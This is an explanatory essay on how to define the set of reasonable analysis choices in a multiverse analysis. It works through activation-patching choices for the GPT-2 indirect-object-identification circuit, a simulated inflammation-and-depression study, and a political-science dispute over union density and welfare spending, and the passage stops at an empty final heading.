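# Defining the space of reasonable analysis choices for an interpretability multiverse

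## What a multiverse analysis is and which choices an interpretability study makes

A multiverse analysis repeats one study under every defensible combination of analysis choices and reports how far the result depends on them. The method comes from psychology and statistics. For example, someone who analyses a survey must decide which respondents to exclude, how to combine the questions into a score and which statistical model to fit. Each decision usually has several options that no reviewer would object to. One complete combination of choices is a *specification*, and it yields one result. The set of specifications that a multiverse analysis runs is its *specification space*.

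Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, are in much the same position. They overwrite parts of a model and observe how its output changes, and there are many ways to do that. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found little agreement on method, with papers tending to differ in how they altered the input and how they scored the effect. A multiverse analysis would show how much these differences matter, but only if its set of specifications is well chosen. Including specifications that nobody should run makes the results vary for uninteresting reasons, while leaving out awkward ones makes the results look more stable than they are. Somebody therefore has to decide which specifications belong in the set and whether they all count equally, and it isn't obvious who should.

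### A circuit for one kind of sentence

GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. (An attention head is a component that moves information from one word position to another.) In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". In this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), two names appear, one of them is repeated as the subject of the last clause, and the model has to produce the other. IOI remains a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it on the same model.

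One simple rule that solves the task is to collect the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output what remains. Wang and colleagues looked for the *circuit* that implements something like this rule, which is the subset of the model's components and connections that produces the behaviour. They arrived at 26 attention heads in seven classes. "Duplicate token" heads register that "John" has already occurred. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) use that signal to make later heads attend less to "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers neutralised everything outside the circuit, it still achieved 87% of the full model's performance. This figure measures the circuit's *faithfulness*, which is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces what the whole model does.

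The list of heads and the 87% both depend on decisions Wang and colleagues had to make, most of which could have gone differently.

### Activation patching, and where the analyst has to choose

The basic tool is activation patching. An activation is the set of numbers that a component puts out on a given input, and patching means overwriting it with numbers from somewhere else. In the version that Zhang and Nanda describe, the procedure for IOI goes like this:

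1. Run the model on the clean prompt, the one about Mary and John, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a changed prompt, known as the *counterfactual input* or corrupted prompt. It might end "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John".
3. Run the changed prompt again, but overwrite one head's activation with the one from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards "Mary", then repeat for the other 143 heads.

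Suppose the model scores "Mary" 3.5 higher than "John" on the clean prompt and 3.5 lower on the changed one. A patch that makes the two scores equal has recovered half of the behaviour. If patching a head recovers a large share of the behaviour, that head is a candidate for the circuit.

The analyst first has to choose the prompts. Wang and colleagues generated theirs from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects, and the circuit they found is a claim about the model's behaviour on those prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching supports no conclusion about the model's behaviour outside the distribution of prompts used. Even a small change to the prompts can alter that behaviour. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names occurred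 twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary prompts.

Researchers must also choose a counterfactual input. Patching finds the components that respond to the *difference* between two prompts, so the choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Changing only the final subject, from "John gave" to "Mary gave", changes both which name is the answer and whether that name came first or second. If the opening names are also swapped, the answer changes but its position does not. A head that tracks only position will therefore show an effect in the first experiment but not in the second. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice and the sentence had no single plausible answer.

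The third choice is the *ablation*, which replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value to see what the model loses. Wang and colleagues tried zero, the obvious value, but got noisy results, perhaps because zero is arbitrary and later components may rely on the usual average. They instead used the mean activation over their three-name sentences, computed separately for each template. Averaging removes what varies between those sentences (the particular names) and keeps what they share (the grammar, and the fact that a name comes next). Other researchers take the activation from a single counterfactual prompt, which they call resampling, or add random noise to the input.

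The analyst also chooses the direction of patching, either pasting clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour, or pasting corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can identify different components, using a toy circuit in which component C works only if A and B both do. Restoring A or B alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so the restoring experiment finds only C. The breaking experiment finds all three. If C needs only one of A and B, the results reverse, because breaking either one has no effect while the other still works. Real models also contain components that can replace others. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads that had been nearly idle took over the copying.

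The choice of metric also affects the results. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, its logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues mostly used the *logit difference*, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 examples it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. Yet the average probability of the right name was 49%, because the model also gives probability to continuations that are neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, and the gap between that figure and 99.3% probably has more to do with scoring than with the model's ability. A third common metric, the KL divergence, measures how far the whole distribution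 over next tokens has shifted. The metric also affects which components a study identifies. Zhang and Nanda found that analysts who score by probability can overlook heads that push against the right answer, and the IOI circuit has some of those.

With 144 heads, an analyst can try every layer. In other studies, the analyst picks one layer or patches several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared single-layer and joint patching for MLPs, the blocks between attention layers that process each position separately. Patching a sliding window of adjacent layers gave a more pronounced peak than patching each layer alone and adding up the effects.

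Researchers also choose which unit to patch. Wang and colleagues patched heads but not MLPs. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little damage, but knocking out all of them together left the model unable to do the task, so their circuit consists only of heads partly because they looked only at heads. They could also have patched whole layers, single neurons, or the features of a *dictionary*, which is a learned set of features into which activations decompose. A dictionary usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. Researchers who patch features must also choose which dictionary to use.

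Finally, the analyst needs a threshold for the 144 effect sizes. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean effect. Under that rule, with the logit difference as the metric, they recovered only one of the three name movers with either of their two methods of corrupting the prompt. Wang and colleagues relied instead on a more selective form of patching and much inspection by hand. For the stand-in heads, they took those with the largest effects and chose to stop at eight.

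The final faithfulness score doesn't reliably catch bad choices. The 26-head circuit fell short of the full model's logit difference of 3.56 by 0.46, hence the 87%. A smaller circuit, without the stand-ins or the heads that push against the answer, differed from the full model by only 0.1. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because the smaller one was easier to prove incomplete. When they removed the same heads from the full model and the smaller circuit, the two behaved very differently.

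### How a few options become thousands

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) broke the ablation step into six choices and listed the options in use for each. The table shows these alongside the five kinds of name change that Heimersheim and Nanda list for IOI prompts and the three metrics that Zhang and Nanda define.

| Choice | Options | Number |
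|---|---|---|
| Granularity | heads and MLPs; heads split by their three inputs, and MLPs; heads and single neurons; sparse features | 4 |
| Component | a node (one part's whole output); an edge (what one part passes to one other); a branch (a full path from input to output) | 3 |
| Replacement value | resampled, zero, mean, noise | 4 |
| Token positions | all; only those in the circuit's definition | 2 |
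| Direction | break a clean run; restore a corrupted one | 2 |
| Set | the circuit; everything outside it | 2 |
| Counterfactual prompt | five ways of changing the names | 5 |
| Metric | probability, logit difference, KL divergence | 3 |

The first six rows give 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 ways to ablate. Five counterfactual prompts and three metrics bring the total to 5,760. Some of these are duplicates, since zero ablation and noise don't use a counterfactual prompt, and removing them leaves 3,456. Three possible thresholds for admitting a head would triple that to 10,368, which still excludes the choices of template, layers and dictionary.

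This variety appears in published work. Miller and colleagues tabulated the methods of seven well-known papers, including the IOI study, and each differed from all the others in at least one respect.

The work of running thousands of specifications used to deter researchers from multiverse analysis, but it is becoming less of an obstacle. Jessica Hullman points out in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?* that one can already give a paper to an AI agent and have it find the decision points and vary them. Deciding which variations belong in the analysis is still difficult.

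### What makes a specification reasonable

The term "multiverse analysis" dates from 2016, when the statistician Andrew Gelman and three co-authors re-examined a study by Durante and colleagues that had linked women's fertility and relationship status to, among other things, their political attitudes. According to *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, the 2016 team ran 120 to 210 specifications and decided which options were reasonable by looking at what Durante and colleagues had done in their other publications. Later multiverses have grown to thousands and even billions of models. A recent guide, *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), proposes "multiverse analysis" as an umbrella term for any transparent and systematic procedure of this kind.

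Specification curve analysis is closely related to multiverse analysis. It sorts the estimates from all specifications by size, plots them as a curve and shows underneath which choices produced each point. It then applies a statistical test to the whole curve. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) sets three conditions for a "reasonable" specification. It must be consistent with the underlying theory, the analyst must expect it to be statistically valid, and it must not be redundant with another specification in the set. In the published version, *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), the first condition is that the specification must be a sensible test of the research question.

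Their example of redundancy is taking the logarithm of *x* + 1 or of *x* + 1.1. Either is fine, but including both counts one analysis twice. The same would happen in an IOI study that reported both the logit difference and the logit difference divided by a constant, since both would rank the heads in the same order. Wang and colleagues' reason for not averaging over ordinary IOI sentences illustrates the first condition. A name occurs twice in every such sentence, so the average preserves that information, and testing a circuit that receives it doesn't show whether the circuit can detect the repetition itself. On validity, Zhang and Nanda suspect that random noise pushes a model so far from its normal inputs that its internal mechanisms break. If they are right, a patching result under noise may describe a damaged model.

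Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a 2014 claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously. Critics had replied with four letters, each proposing a different analysis. Simonsohn's team identified five major decisions and listed the options they considered reasonable for each, which gave 1,728 specifications. Most gave an effect in the predicted direction, but only 37 would have supported the original finding. To test the curve as a whole, the team shuffled the names among the hurricanes many times and re-ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled data set to see what curves look like when names have no effect.

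In the supplement to the 2020 paper, Simonsohn and colleagues justify that space option by option, for a mix of reasons. They exclude one regression model because it suits data with many zeros, and only about a tenth of the storms caused no deaths. They include another, although a published article advises against it, because they doubt that the article's simulations carry over to real data and because a well-cited paper on disaster deaths had used the model. They say that adding storms from elsewhere in the world would have been sensible and easy, but they left them out because most studies cannot extend their data in that way. These choices are reasonable, but another team could still have come up with a different list. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that competent researchers disagree about which specifications are valid and that the method will not end those debates.

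Options that are reasonable on their own can be unreasonable together, so combinations need checking too. Short and colleagues call an analysis defensible if it could survive peer review as the only analysis in the paper, and they apply that standard to the whole pipeline rather than to each option separately. In the IOI table, for example, averaging and swapping the two names in the prompt are each reasonable ablation choices, but averaging over swapped prompts still means averaging over sentences in which a name occurs twice. Feasibility also limits the options. Miller and colleagues ran no branch experiments because the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers.

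### Two analyses can answer two questions

Even a specification that passes all these tests may not belong with its neighbours, because it may measure something else. The technical word here is *estimand*, the exact quantity that an analysis tries to estimate. Take two ways of testing the IOI circuit:

- Zero ablation outside the circuit: how well can these heads work out that a name is due *and* choose the right one?
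- Mean ablation outside the circuit: how well can they choose the right name, *given* that a name is due?

Miller and colleagues draw this distinction and conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. If the circuit does well under mean ablation and badly under zero ablation, the two results don't contradict each other, because the two ablations define different tasks. Short and colleagues give a similar example from psychology. Some researchers score a detection task by the proportion of correct responses, and others by a sensitivity index that corrects for a tendency to say yes. Both scores are common and defensible, but the first measures overall performance and the second measures sensitivity apart from bias.

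A spread of results across several estimands therefore reflects both uncertainty about the answer and vagueness about the question. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the multiverse.

### Critique, persuasion and inference

One of the three uses that Rohrer and colleagues distinguish is critique, as in the 2016 re-analysis, which showed what researchers in that field could plausibly have done with the same data and how the conclusion would have changed. A critique can include any analysis the researchers might realistically have run, even if the estimands differ, provided that researchers might in fact have switched from one estimand to another. They often do so without noticing, because the verbal question is loose enough to cover both. A critique of the IOI literature could therefore include all seven methods that Miller and colleagues tabulated, as well as zero ablation and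 noise if people use them. If the faithfulness scores varied widely, that would be a fair criticism of anyone who reports a single score without saying what it measures.

When the aim is persuasion, the situation is nearly reversed, because the researchers already hold a conclusion and want to show that no reasonable choice would overturn it. Rohrer and two co-authors did this in 2017 for birth order and narrow personality traits such as risk-taking. For almost every trait, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference between earlier-born and later-born siblings. Such a space has to satisfy sceptics, because a multiverse without the analysis that a sceptic thinks correct gives that sceptic no reason to change their mind. Orben and Przybylski faced this problem after their 2019 specification curve analysis of three data sets found only a small association between adolescents'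 use of digital technology and their well-being. Twenge and colleagues rejected some of the choices, ran their own specification curve analysis on the same data, looked specifically at girls and social media, and reported a substantial negative association.

Inference, in which the analyst uses the multiverse to help find an unknown answer, is the most demanding use. Rohrer and colleagues argue that it requires all the specifications to target one coherent estimand, which can shrink the space drastically. Suppose the question is how much of the preference for "Mary" over "John" the IOI circuit preserves, given that the next word should be a name. That fixes the metric as the logit difference and rules out zero ablation. Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by connections between heads at particular positions, and Miller and colleagues hold that the test should then use edges and those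 positions too. If the analyst also keeps the three-name prompts and ablates everything outside the circuit in a clean run, only two of the 3,456 specifications remain, one with mean ablation and one with resample ablation.

Some harmless variation would remain in how many sentences to draw and which ones. But even those two specifications may not share an estimand. The mean carries no particular name, while a resampled activation carries the names from another sentence and may steer the heads that read it toward those wrong names. Del Giudice and Gangestad classify options as known equivalents (type E), known non-equivalents (type N) or uncertain cases (type U), and would presumably call this one type U. Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain cases to be common in practice.

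## A simulated study in which almost all specifications were unjustified

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) introduced types E, N and U in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* because they thought psychologists were filling multiverses with options that nobody had shown to be interchangeable. To demonstrate the danger, they simulated data for an invented study. They built the effect into the data, so they knew what a good analysis should find.

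In the simulated study, hypothetical researchers test whether inflammation makes people depressed, using data from 300 participants. The true direct effect is 0.20, meaning that someone whose inflammation is one standard deviation higher is 0.20 standard deviations more depressed, other things being equal. The researchers cannot observe inflammation itself, only four biomarkers that track it imperfectly. Three of the biomarkers have a *validity*, or correlation with actual inflammation, of 0.60, and the fourth has a validity of only 0.20. The data also cover age, pain, fatigue and a genetic tendency to inflammation. Del Giudice and Gangestad replaced three values of each biomarker with extreme ones to imitate laboratory errors.

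### 1,216 specifications with a median near zero

They first built a multiverse mechanically, generating as many options as they could for three common choices:

- **Predictor (19 options).** Each biomarker alone (4), each biomarker with the other three held constant (4), and every possible composite of two, three or four biomarkers (11).
- **Covariates (16 options).** A covariate is a variable that the regression holds constant. Age, pain, fatigue and genotype can each be in or out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 sets.
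- **Outliers (4 options).** Keep everyone, or exclude people with extreme values by one of three common cutoffs.

That makes 19 × 16 × 4 = 1,216 regressions. The median effect was 0.01, and estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25. Only 27% were statistically significant, and these included both positive and negative effects. Anyone who took the median as a robust summary would conclude that inflammation has no effect on depression. Del Giudice and Gangestad repeated the analyses on 500 further simulated samples to check that their data set wasn't unusual.

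### Why one covariate reverses the result

Most of the problems come from the fatigue variable. The effect of holding a variable constant in a regression depends on its position among the causes and effects, and Del Giudice and Gangestad distinguish three such positions in their supplement.

Age is a *confounder* because it affects both inflammation and depression. If the regression omits age, the estimated effect of inflammation will include some of the effect of age, so the regression has to control for age.

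Pain is a *mediator*, a step between cause and effect. Inflammation causes pain, and pain makes people depressed. Holding pain constant gives the direct effect of inflammation on depression, the part that doesn't pass through pain, while leaving it out of the model gives the total effect by all routes. Either can be worth knowing, but this study is about the direct effect, so it must hold pain constant.

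Fatigue is a *collider*, which means that the supposed cause and the supposed effect both influence it. Inflammation and depression both make people tired. If two people are equally tired but one has less inflammation, more of that person's tiredness must come from other causes, possibly depression. Among equally tired people, the less inflamed therefore tend to be more depressed, even if inflammation has no effect on depression. Holding fatigue constant thus creates a negative association, which in the simulation is large enough to cancel or outweigh the real positive one.

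Eight of the 16 covariate sets include fatigue. Specifications with fatigue tended to give negative estimates, and the others tended to give positive ones. Pooling the two halves gives roughly the median of 0.01.

But if fatigue caused depression, rather than the reverse, it would be a mediator like pain. A study of the direct effect would then have to control for fatigue instead of leaving it out.

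### Three ways in which options can differ

Del Giudice and Gangestad complain that analysts call options arbitrary without checking whether they should expect the same answer from each. They give three reasons why the answers might differ, and say there are others.

*Measurement nonequivalence* means that some options measure the intended thing better than others. A poor measure shrinks the estimated effect. If covariates are ignored, a true effect of 0.20 is estimated at about 0.12 using a biomarker with validity 0.60 and at about 0.04 using one with validity 0.20. In a real example, Orben and Przybylski's study of teenagers and digital technology, one well-being questionnaire has 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores is signal rather than noise. Orben and Przybylski also scored well-being by single items and by small combinations of items.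 Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate the reliability of a single item at 0.14 and of four items together at 0.39, and they count more than 15,000 such shortened measures in the multiverse. Measures like these would be expected to produce small associations regardless of technology's true effect on teenagers.

Holding the other biomarkers constant also makes a measure less valid, because it removes what the biomarkers share, which is the part that reflects inflammation. According to the supplement, if five measures each have a validity of 0.80, including them all in one regression lowers the validity of each to 0.42.

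With *effect nonequivalence*, the options have different estimands, as when one regression holds pain constant and another doesn't. Researchers have disagreed sharply about whether to vary covariates in this way. Simonsohn and colleagues advised against it for robustness tests in 2018, arguing that analyses with different covariates answer different questions. In 2015, Patel and colleagues had built a multiverse by varying only the covariates. They estimated what predicts death while holding constant every possible combination of 13 variables, including heart disease, diabetes and drinking. If a risk factor kills people partly by causing heart disease, its estimated effect should change when the regression holds heart disease constant. Del Giudice and Gangestad object to treating such a change as instability.

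*Power or precision nonequivalence* arises when the options estimate the same effect but with different amounts of noise. Palpacuer and colleagues ran 9,216 meta-analyses comparing two drugs, each including between five and 42 studies depending on its inclusion rules. An estimate from five studies will often differ greatly from one based on 42 by chance alone.

### What each type of decision implies for the space

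These checks sort every choice into one of three types, each with its own rule.

In a type E decision, the analyst has reason to think that the options measure the concept being studied about equally well, target the same effect and are similarly precise. Any differences in the results should come from sampling and quirks of the data. These options belong together in one specification space, even if they aren't perfectly equal. A simulation can show how much inequality would change the conclusion.

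In a type N decision, the analyst has reason to think that the options are not equivalent and that some are better for the question asked. The multiverse should exclude the inferior options. An analyst who is still interested in them, perhaps to learn the total effect as well, should run them as a separate analysis.

A decision is type U when the analyst has no reason to expect the options to be either equivalent or nonequivalent, or when the options clearly differ but no one knows which is better. The analyst also has no preference in a type E decision, where the choice shouldn't matter, but in a type U decision it may matter a great deal. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore want a separate, openly exploratory analysis for each option. Short and colleagues are more permissive and let the researcher decide whether to include uncertain options, depending on how exploratory the multiverse is.

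### From 1,216 specifications to two sets of six

Applied to the simulated study, the rules remove nearly everything.

| Choice | Reasoning | Type | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single biomarkers or a broad composite | A composite of several biomarkers has higher validity | N | Composites of three or four |
| Fourth biomarker in the composite or not | Including it costs at most about 0.06 in validity | E | Both |
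| Age and pain | The direct effect requires holding both constant | N | Both in |
| Genotype | Including it may reduce precision | N | Out |
| Fatigue | Collider or mediator, and nobody knows which | U | Two separate multiverses |
| Exclude outliers or keep everyone | The researchers expect some faulty readings | N | Exclude |
| Which cutoff | Every cutoff leaves between 283 and 289 people | E | All three |

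Two composites and three cutoffs make six specifications, once with fatigue left out and once with fatigue held constant.

The fourth biomarker looked like a poor measure of inflammation because it barely correlated with the other three biomarkers (0.06 to 0.08) or with the genotype that is supposed to promote inflammation (−0.01). An analyst could see this without checking whether the biomarker predicted depression. Dropping a biomarker because it failed to predict depression would have been p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result.

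Del Giudice and Gangestad generated the data with fatigue as a collider. In the multiverse that treats it as one, all six estimates were positive and significant, ranging from 0.14 to 0.16 with a median of 0.15. The shortfall from 0.20 is about what would be expected from imperfect measurement, because the two composites have validities a little under 0.80. In the multiverse that treats fatigue as a mediator, the estimates ranged from −0.04 to 0.01 with a median of −0.02, and none was significant.

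The conclusion hardly changes with the composite or the cutoff, but it does depend on whether fatigue causes depression or depression causes fatigue. Researchers now have a specific disagreement to resolve instead of a vague impression of fragility. The existing data can't settle it because both causal models imply the same pattern of associations among the variables. That would take an experiment, such as treating people's fatigue and seeing whether their mood improves.

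### How unjustified options crowd out justified ones

Only 12 of the 1,216 specifications, or about 1%, were justified, and only six of those use the correct causal model. The share is this small because the restrictions on separate choices multiply. For a given view of fatigue, the rules allow two of 19 predictors, one of 16 covariate sets and three of four ways of handling outliers, which leaves 2/19 × 1/16 × 3/4, or about 0.5%, of the specifications.

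If there are *k* choices, each with *m* options of which one is justified, the justified share of the space is 1/*m*ᵏ. Five two-way choices leave 1/32 of the specifications justified, or about 3%. With five three-way choices, the share is 1/243, or 0.4%. The median then reflects almost only unjustified specifications, and adding more choices makes the multiverse look more thorough while shrinking its informative share. Rohrer and colleagues recount a similar complaint that Auspurg made in 2025 about a multiverse of political-science regressions.

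The number of unjustified specifications doesn't measure the harm they do, because an unjustified specification does harm only if it gives a different answer. Keeping the outliers was a mistake by the rules above, but it only moved the estimates somewhat in the negative direction. The choice about fatigue had only two options, yet it did far more damage. An analyst with limited time should probably look first for choices like fatigue, where a wrong option biases the result, and worry less about how many slightly inferior cutoffs are included.

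A careful reader might have spotted the problem in the full multiverse, as Del Giudice and Gangestad partly concede. A specification curve of all 1,216 results shows that the sign of the effect tends to follow fatigue, and they expect most investigators to notice. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, make such patterns easier to see by drawing the multiverse as a tree. An algorithm splits the specifications by whichever option best separates high estimates from low ones, splits each group again in the same way, and then prunes the branches that explain little. For a reduced version of the hurricane multiverse with 144 specifications, the tree shows the one combination of options that systematically gives negative estimates.

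Such a tree would show the analyst in the simulated study that fatigue matters, but not which branch to believe. Linde, Sun and Chan say that their display cannot show whether a decision is defensible. They also note that not everyone reads a multiverse branch by branch, citing a review by Modrák in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses treated the individual specifications as less relevant than the spread of estimates.

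### Can analysts sort their choices reliably?

A simulation with a known truth can show that a careless multiverse may hide a real effect, but not how often this happens. This one also made the sorting unusually easy, because Del Giudice and Gangestad drew the causal diagram themselves and used it to judge age, pain and genotype, leaving only fatigue in doubt. Had their imaginary researchers been equally unsure about all four variables, the rule for type U would have required 16 separate multiverses instead of two. The number of separate analyses grows as fast as the number of specifications, and a reader with 16 conflicting medians isn't obviously better off than one with a messy curve.

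Rohrer and colleagues think that real studies look more like this, because social scientists are often unsure of the causal model underlying their data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gives a rough indication of how common doubtful options are. An AI pipeline proposed 1,857 alternative analysis options for published papers, then rated 952 of them valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. A questionable option isn't the same as a type U decision, because the pipeline rated whether each option was sound, not whether it was equivalent to another. Still, if a third of the options are questionable on their own, analysts probably can't usually be confident that two options are equivalent.

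Even specialists who want to apply the scheme can struggle with it. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed a study that used a language model to detect personality traits in German politicians' speeches and posts. The original researchers compared several algorithms and kept the one that scored best on a test set. By that logic, the choice of algorithm is type N and the lower-scoring algorithms should be excluded. Linde and colleagues instead called it type E, arguing that a test score doesn't show whether an algorithm's errors are skewed in a way that distorts the later analysis, and that other published work had used other algorithms for the same purpose. They acknowledge that one could object to this.

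Type U would have been a better label than type E for the choice of algorithm. Type E options are supposed to be interchangeable, but two of the language models gave consistently much lower estimates than the other algorithms, and Linde and colleagues themselves conclude that researchers can't treat language models as interchangeable. They had already run separate analyses for two statistical models with different estimands, and under type U they would have split each of those analyses further by algorithm. The case matters for interpretability because researchers there also choose between learned tools based on benchmark scores.

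The more worrying objection, raised by Rohrer and colleagues, is that without preregistration, researchers could decide what counts as equivalent based on what supports their result. They could discard awkward options as type N to make a finding look robust, or declare everything type E to discredit it. Even honest analysts may end up with different multiverses if their background knowledge differs.

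Del Giudice and Gangestad anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. They answer that researchers must publish the reason for each classification and support it with evidence or theory, so that readers can see why an option is missing as well as which options are present. Short, Inceler and colleagues have since built software for keeping such a record. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* explains that the user must mark every option as defensible or indefensible, with a text box beside each one for the justification.

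This is not a complete answer, because a clever analyst can always write a respectable reason after seeing the results.

Publishing the reasons for each classification lets others challenge bad ones, and this works best when the reasons are recorded before the results. It does not make honest analysts agree. But it lets readers see exactly which classifications differ between two rival multiverses, which they could not learn by comparing the medians.

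Using the data themselves to test whether options are equivalent can also mislead. Short and colleagues allow this, counting options as equivalent if they give similar enough results on a criterion fixed in advance. That is fine if the criterion is something like reliability, but if it were the effect under study, the surviving specifications would agree by construction.

### Sorting the choices in an interpretability study

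Interpretability researchers have one advantage over the imaginary inflammation team. Within a single pass through a model like GPT-2, information flows from earlier layers to later ones, so nobody has to guess which of two heads in different layers influences the other. Researchers can also intervene on either head directly. Most of the remaining difficulties carry over, and an analyst can sort a choice by asking the following:

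1. **Does every option estimate the quantity the study is about?** Zero and mean ablation of the IOI circuit fail this test, as do direct and total effects. After ablating a head, an analyst can let later heads react, which gives the total effect, or hold them at their normal activations, which gives the direct effect. For the name movers the direct effect would be the larger of the two, because other heads take over when they are gone. Options that differ like this are type N and need separate spaces.
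2. **Does each option measure that quantity about equally well?** For a study that wants to find the heads that push against the right answer, probability is a worse metric than the logit difference and should stay out.
3. **Are the options similarly precise?** Effects averaged over 20 prompts are noisier than effects averaged over 1,000. Two random samples of 1,000 sentences from the same templates, on the other hand, are about as clear a type E choice as the field offers.
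4. **Does the evidence for these answers come from somewhere other than the result under test?** An analyst who suspects that random noise breaks the model can check how far it pushes activations outside their usual range. Dropping noise because it lowered the circuit's faithfulness score would be the equivalent of dropping a biomarker because it failed to predict depression.
5. **If the evidence doesn't decide, what experiment would?** Mean and resample ablation are a type U pair for the IOI circuit, so they get separate analyses for now. An analyst can test directly whether resampled activations steer later heads towards the wrong names, and if the steering turns out to be negligible, the two options can share a space.

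## The dispute over union density and welfare spending

Del Giudice and Gangestad knew which specifications were wrong because they had simulated the data. In 2025, a similar argument began in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) over real data, where nobody knows the right answer. It was about why some welfare states are more generous than others, and came to focus on whether social spending is higher where union density, the share of workers in a trade union, is higher.

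### 396 million regressions

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, assembled yearly data on 33 countries between 1960 and 2016. They picked 18 economic, political and institutional variables that earlier studies had linked to welfare generosity. Each variable took a turn as the suspected cause while the others served as possible controls. Since any variable can be in or out of a regression, and at least one must be in, there are 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 sets. They ran each set under every combination of five further choices:

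| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | samples based on type of welfare state | 7 |
| Years | 1980–2000, 2000–2016, 1980–2016 | 3 |
| Outcome | different measures of welfare generosity | 6 |
| Fixed effects | none, country, year, both | 4 |
| Standard errors | different ways of estimating the uncertainty | 3 |

A country fixed effect removes whatever is constant about a country, so the regression compares Sweden with itself in other years instead of with the United States. A year fixed effect removes whatever affected all the countries in the same year. The five choices give 1,512 combinations, and running each one with every control set gives 396,360,216 regressions.

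Ganslmeier and Vlandas used a lenient cutoff for statistical significance, P < 0.1, but most of the 18 variables were significant in only 20% to 40% of their estimates. Almost all had many positive and many negative estimates. Some of this is expected, since a variable with no association should pass that cutoff about 10% of the time, with positive and negative results equally likely. But the results fell far short of the 90% benchmark that Ganslmeier and Vlandas drew on their charts.

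Ganslmeier and Vlandas repeated the analysis for democratization, public services in Chinese regions and Europeans' trust in institutions. The results for the first two resembled the welfare case. The trust results were more stable, which they attribute partly to the survey's larger sample. Education and satisfaction with the government kept their expected signs. The method therefore doesn't make every result look fragile, and they write in The Loop's *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science* that their findings don't mean that nothing is robust.

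### The choices that moved the results most

To find the source of the instability, Ganslmeier and Vlandas drew a specification at random, changed one choice and checked whether the verdict switched between positive, negative and not significant. They did this 50,000 times. Changing which countries or years were included switched the verdict far more often than changing the controls. They also trained a neural network to predict the verdict from the choices. The controls contributed least to its predictions and the type of standard error second least, while the sample and the outcome measure contributed much more.

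This is a useful finding, because older sensitivity analyses focused on controls. But the sample and the outcome measure are also the choices most likely to change the question being asked. Unions might have raised spending in 1980–2000 and stopped doing so afterwards, or raised pensions without raising unemployment benefits. Two regressions could then give different results and both be correct.

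### Auspurg's objection

Katrin Auspurg, a sociologist at LMU Munich, replied in a PNAS letter titled *Robustness is better assessed with a few thoughtful models than with billions of regressions*. According to Rohrer and colleagues, she argues that many of the regressions are unjustified once the analyst chooses a clear estimand, and that those regressions produced much of the variability. The original multiverse therefore overstates the uncertainty of the answer, because it includes uncertainty about what was being estimated.

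The control sets show how this can happen. If unions raise spending partly by helping left-wing parties into government, the governing party is a mediator, like pain in the inflammation study, and controlling for it changes the estimand. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran regressions with and without each variable, including this one, regardless of its causal role. If an analyst studying union density could decide whether just eight of the other 17 variables belonged in the regression, only one in 256 of the control sets would remain.

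Ganslmeier and Vlandas had anticipated the complaint, and cited Del Giudice and Gangestad on it. They tried three remedies:

- They dropped regressions in which the variable of interest had a correlation above 0.5 with any control, as well as those with more than one measure of party politics.
- They kept only the 10% of regressions that fitted the data best.
- They kept everything but gave more weight to regressions that fitted better.

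The results hardly changed. However, none of these remedies selects regressions by whether they answer the question. A strong confounder is correlated with the supposed cause, so the first rule can exclude the regressions that control for it. Selecting by fit can also favor the wrong regressions. In the inflammation example, controlling for fatigue would have improved the fit, because fatigue helps to predict depression, even though it ruined the estimate. Auspurg objects to both selection by fit and mechanical crossing, according to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025).

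Ganslmeier and Vlandas also showed that small random samples of the specification space gave nearly the same results as the whole space. Sampling saves computing time, but it doesn't answer Auspurg's objection, since a random sample contains about the same proportion of unjustified regressions as the whole space.

### What counts as justified

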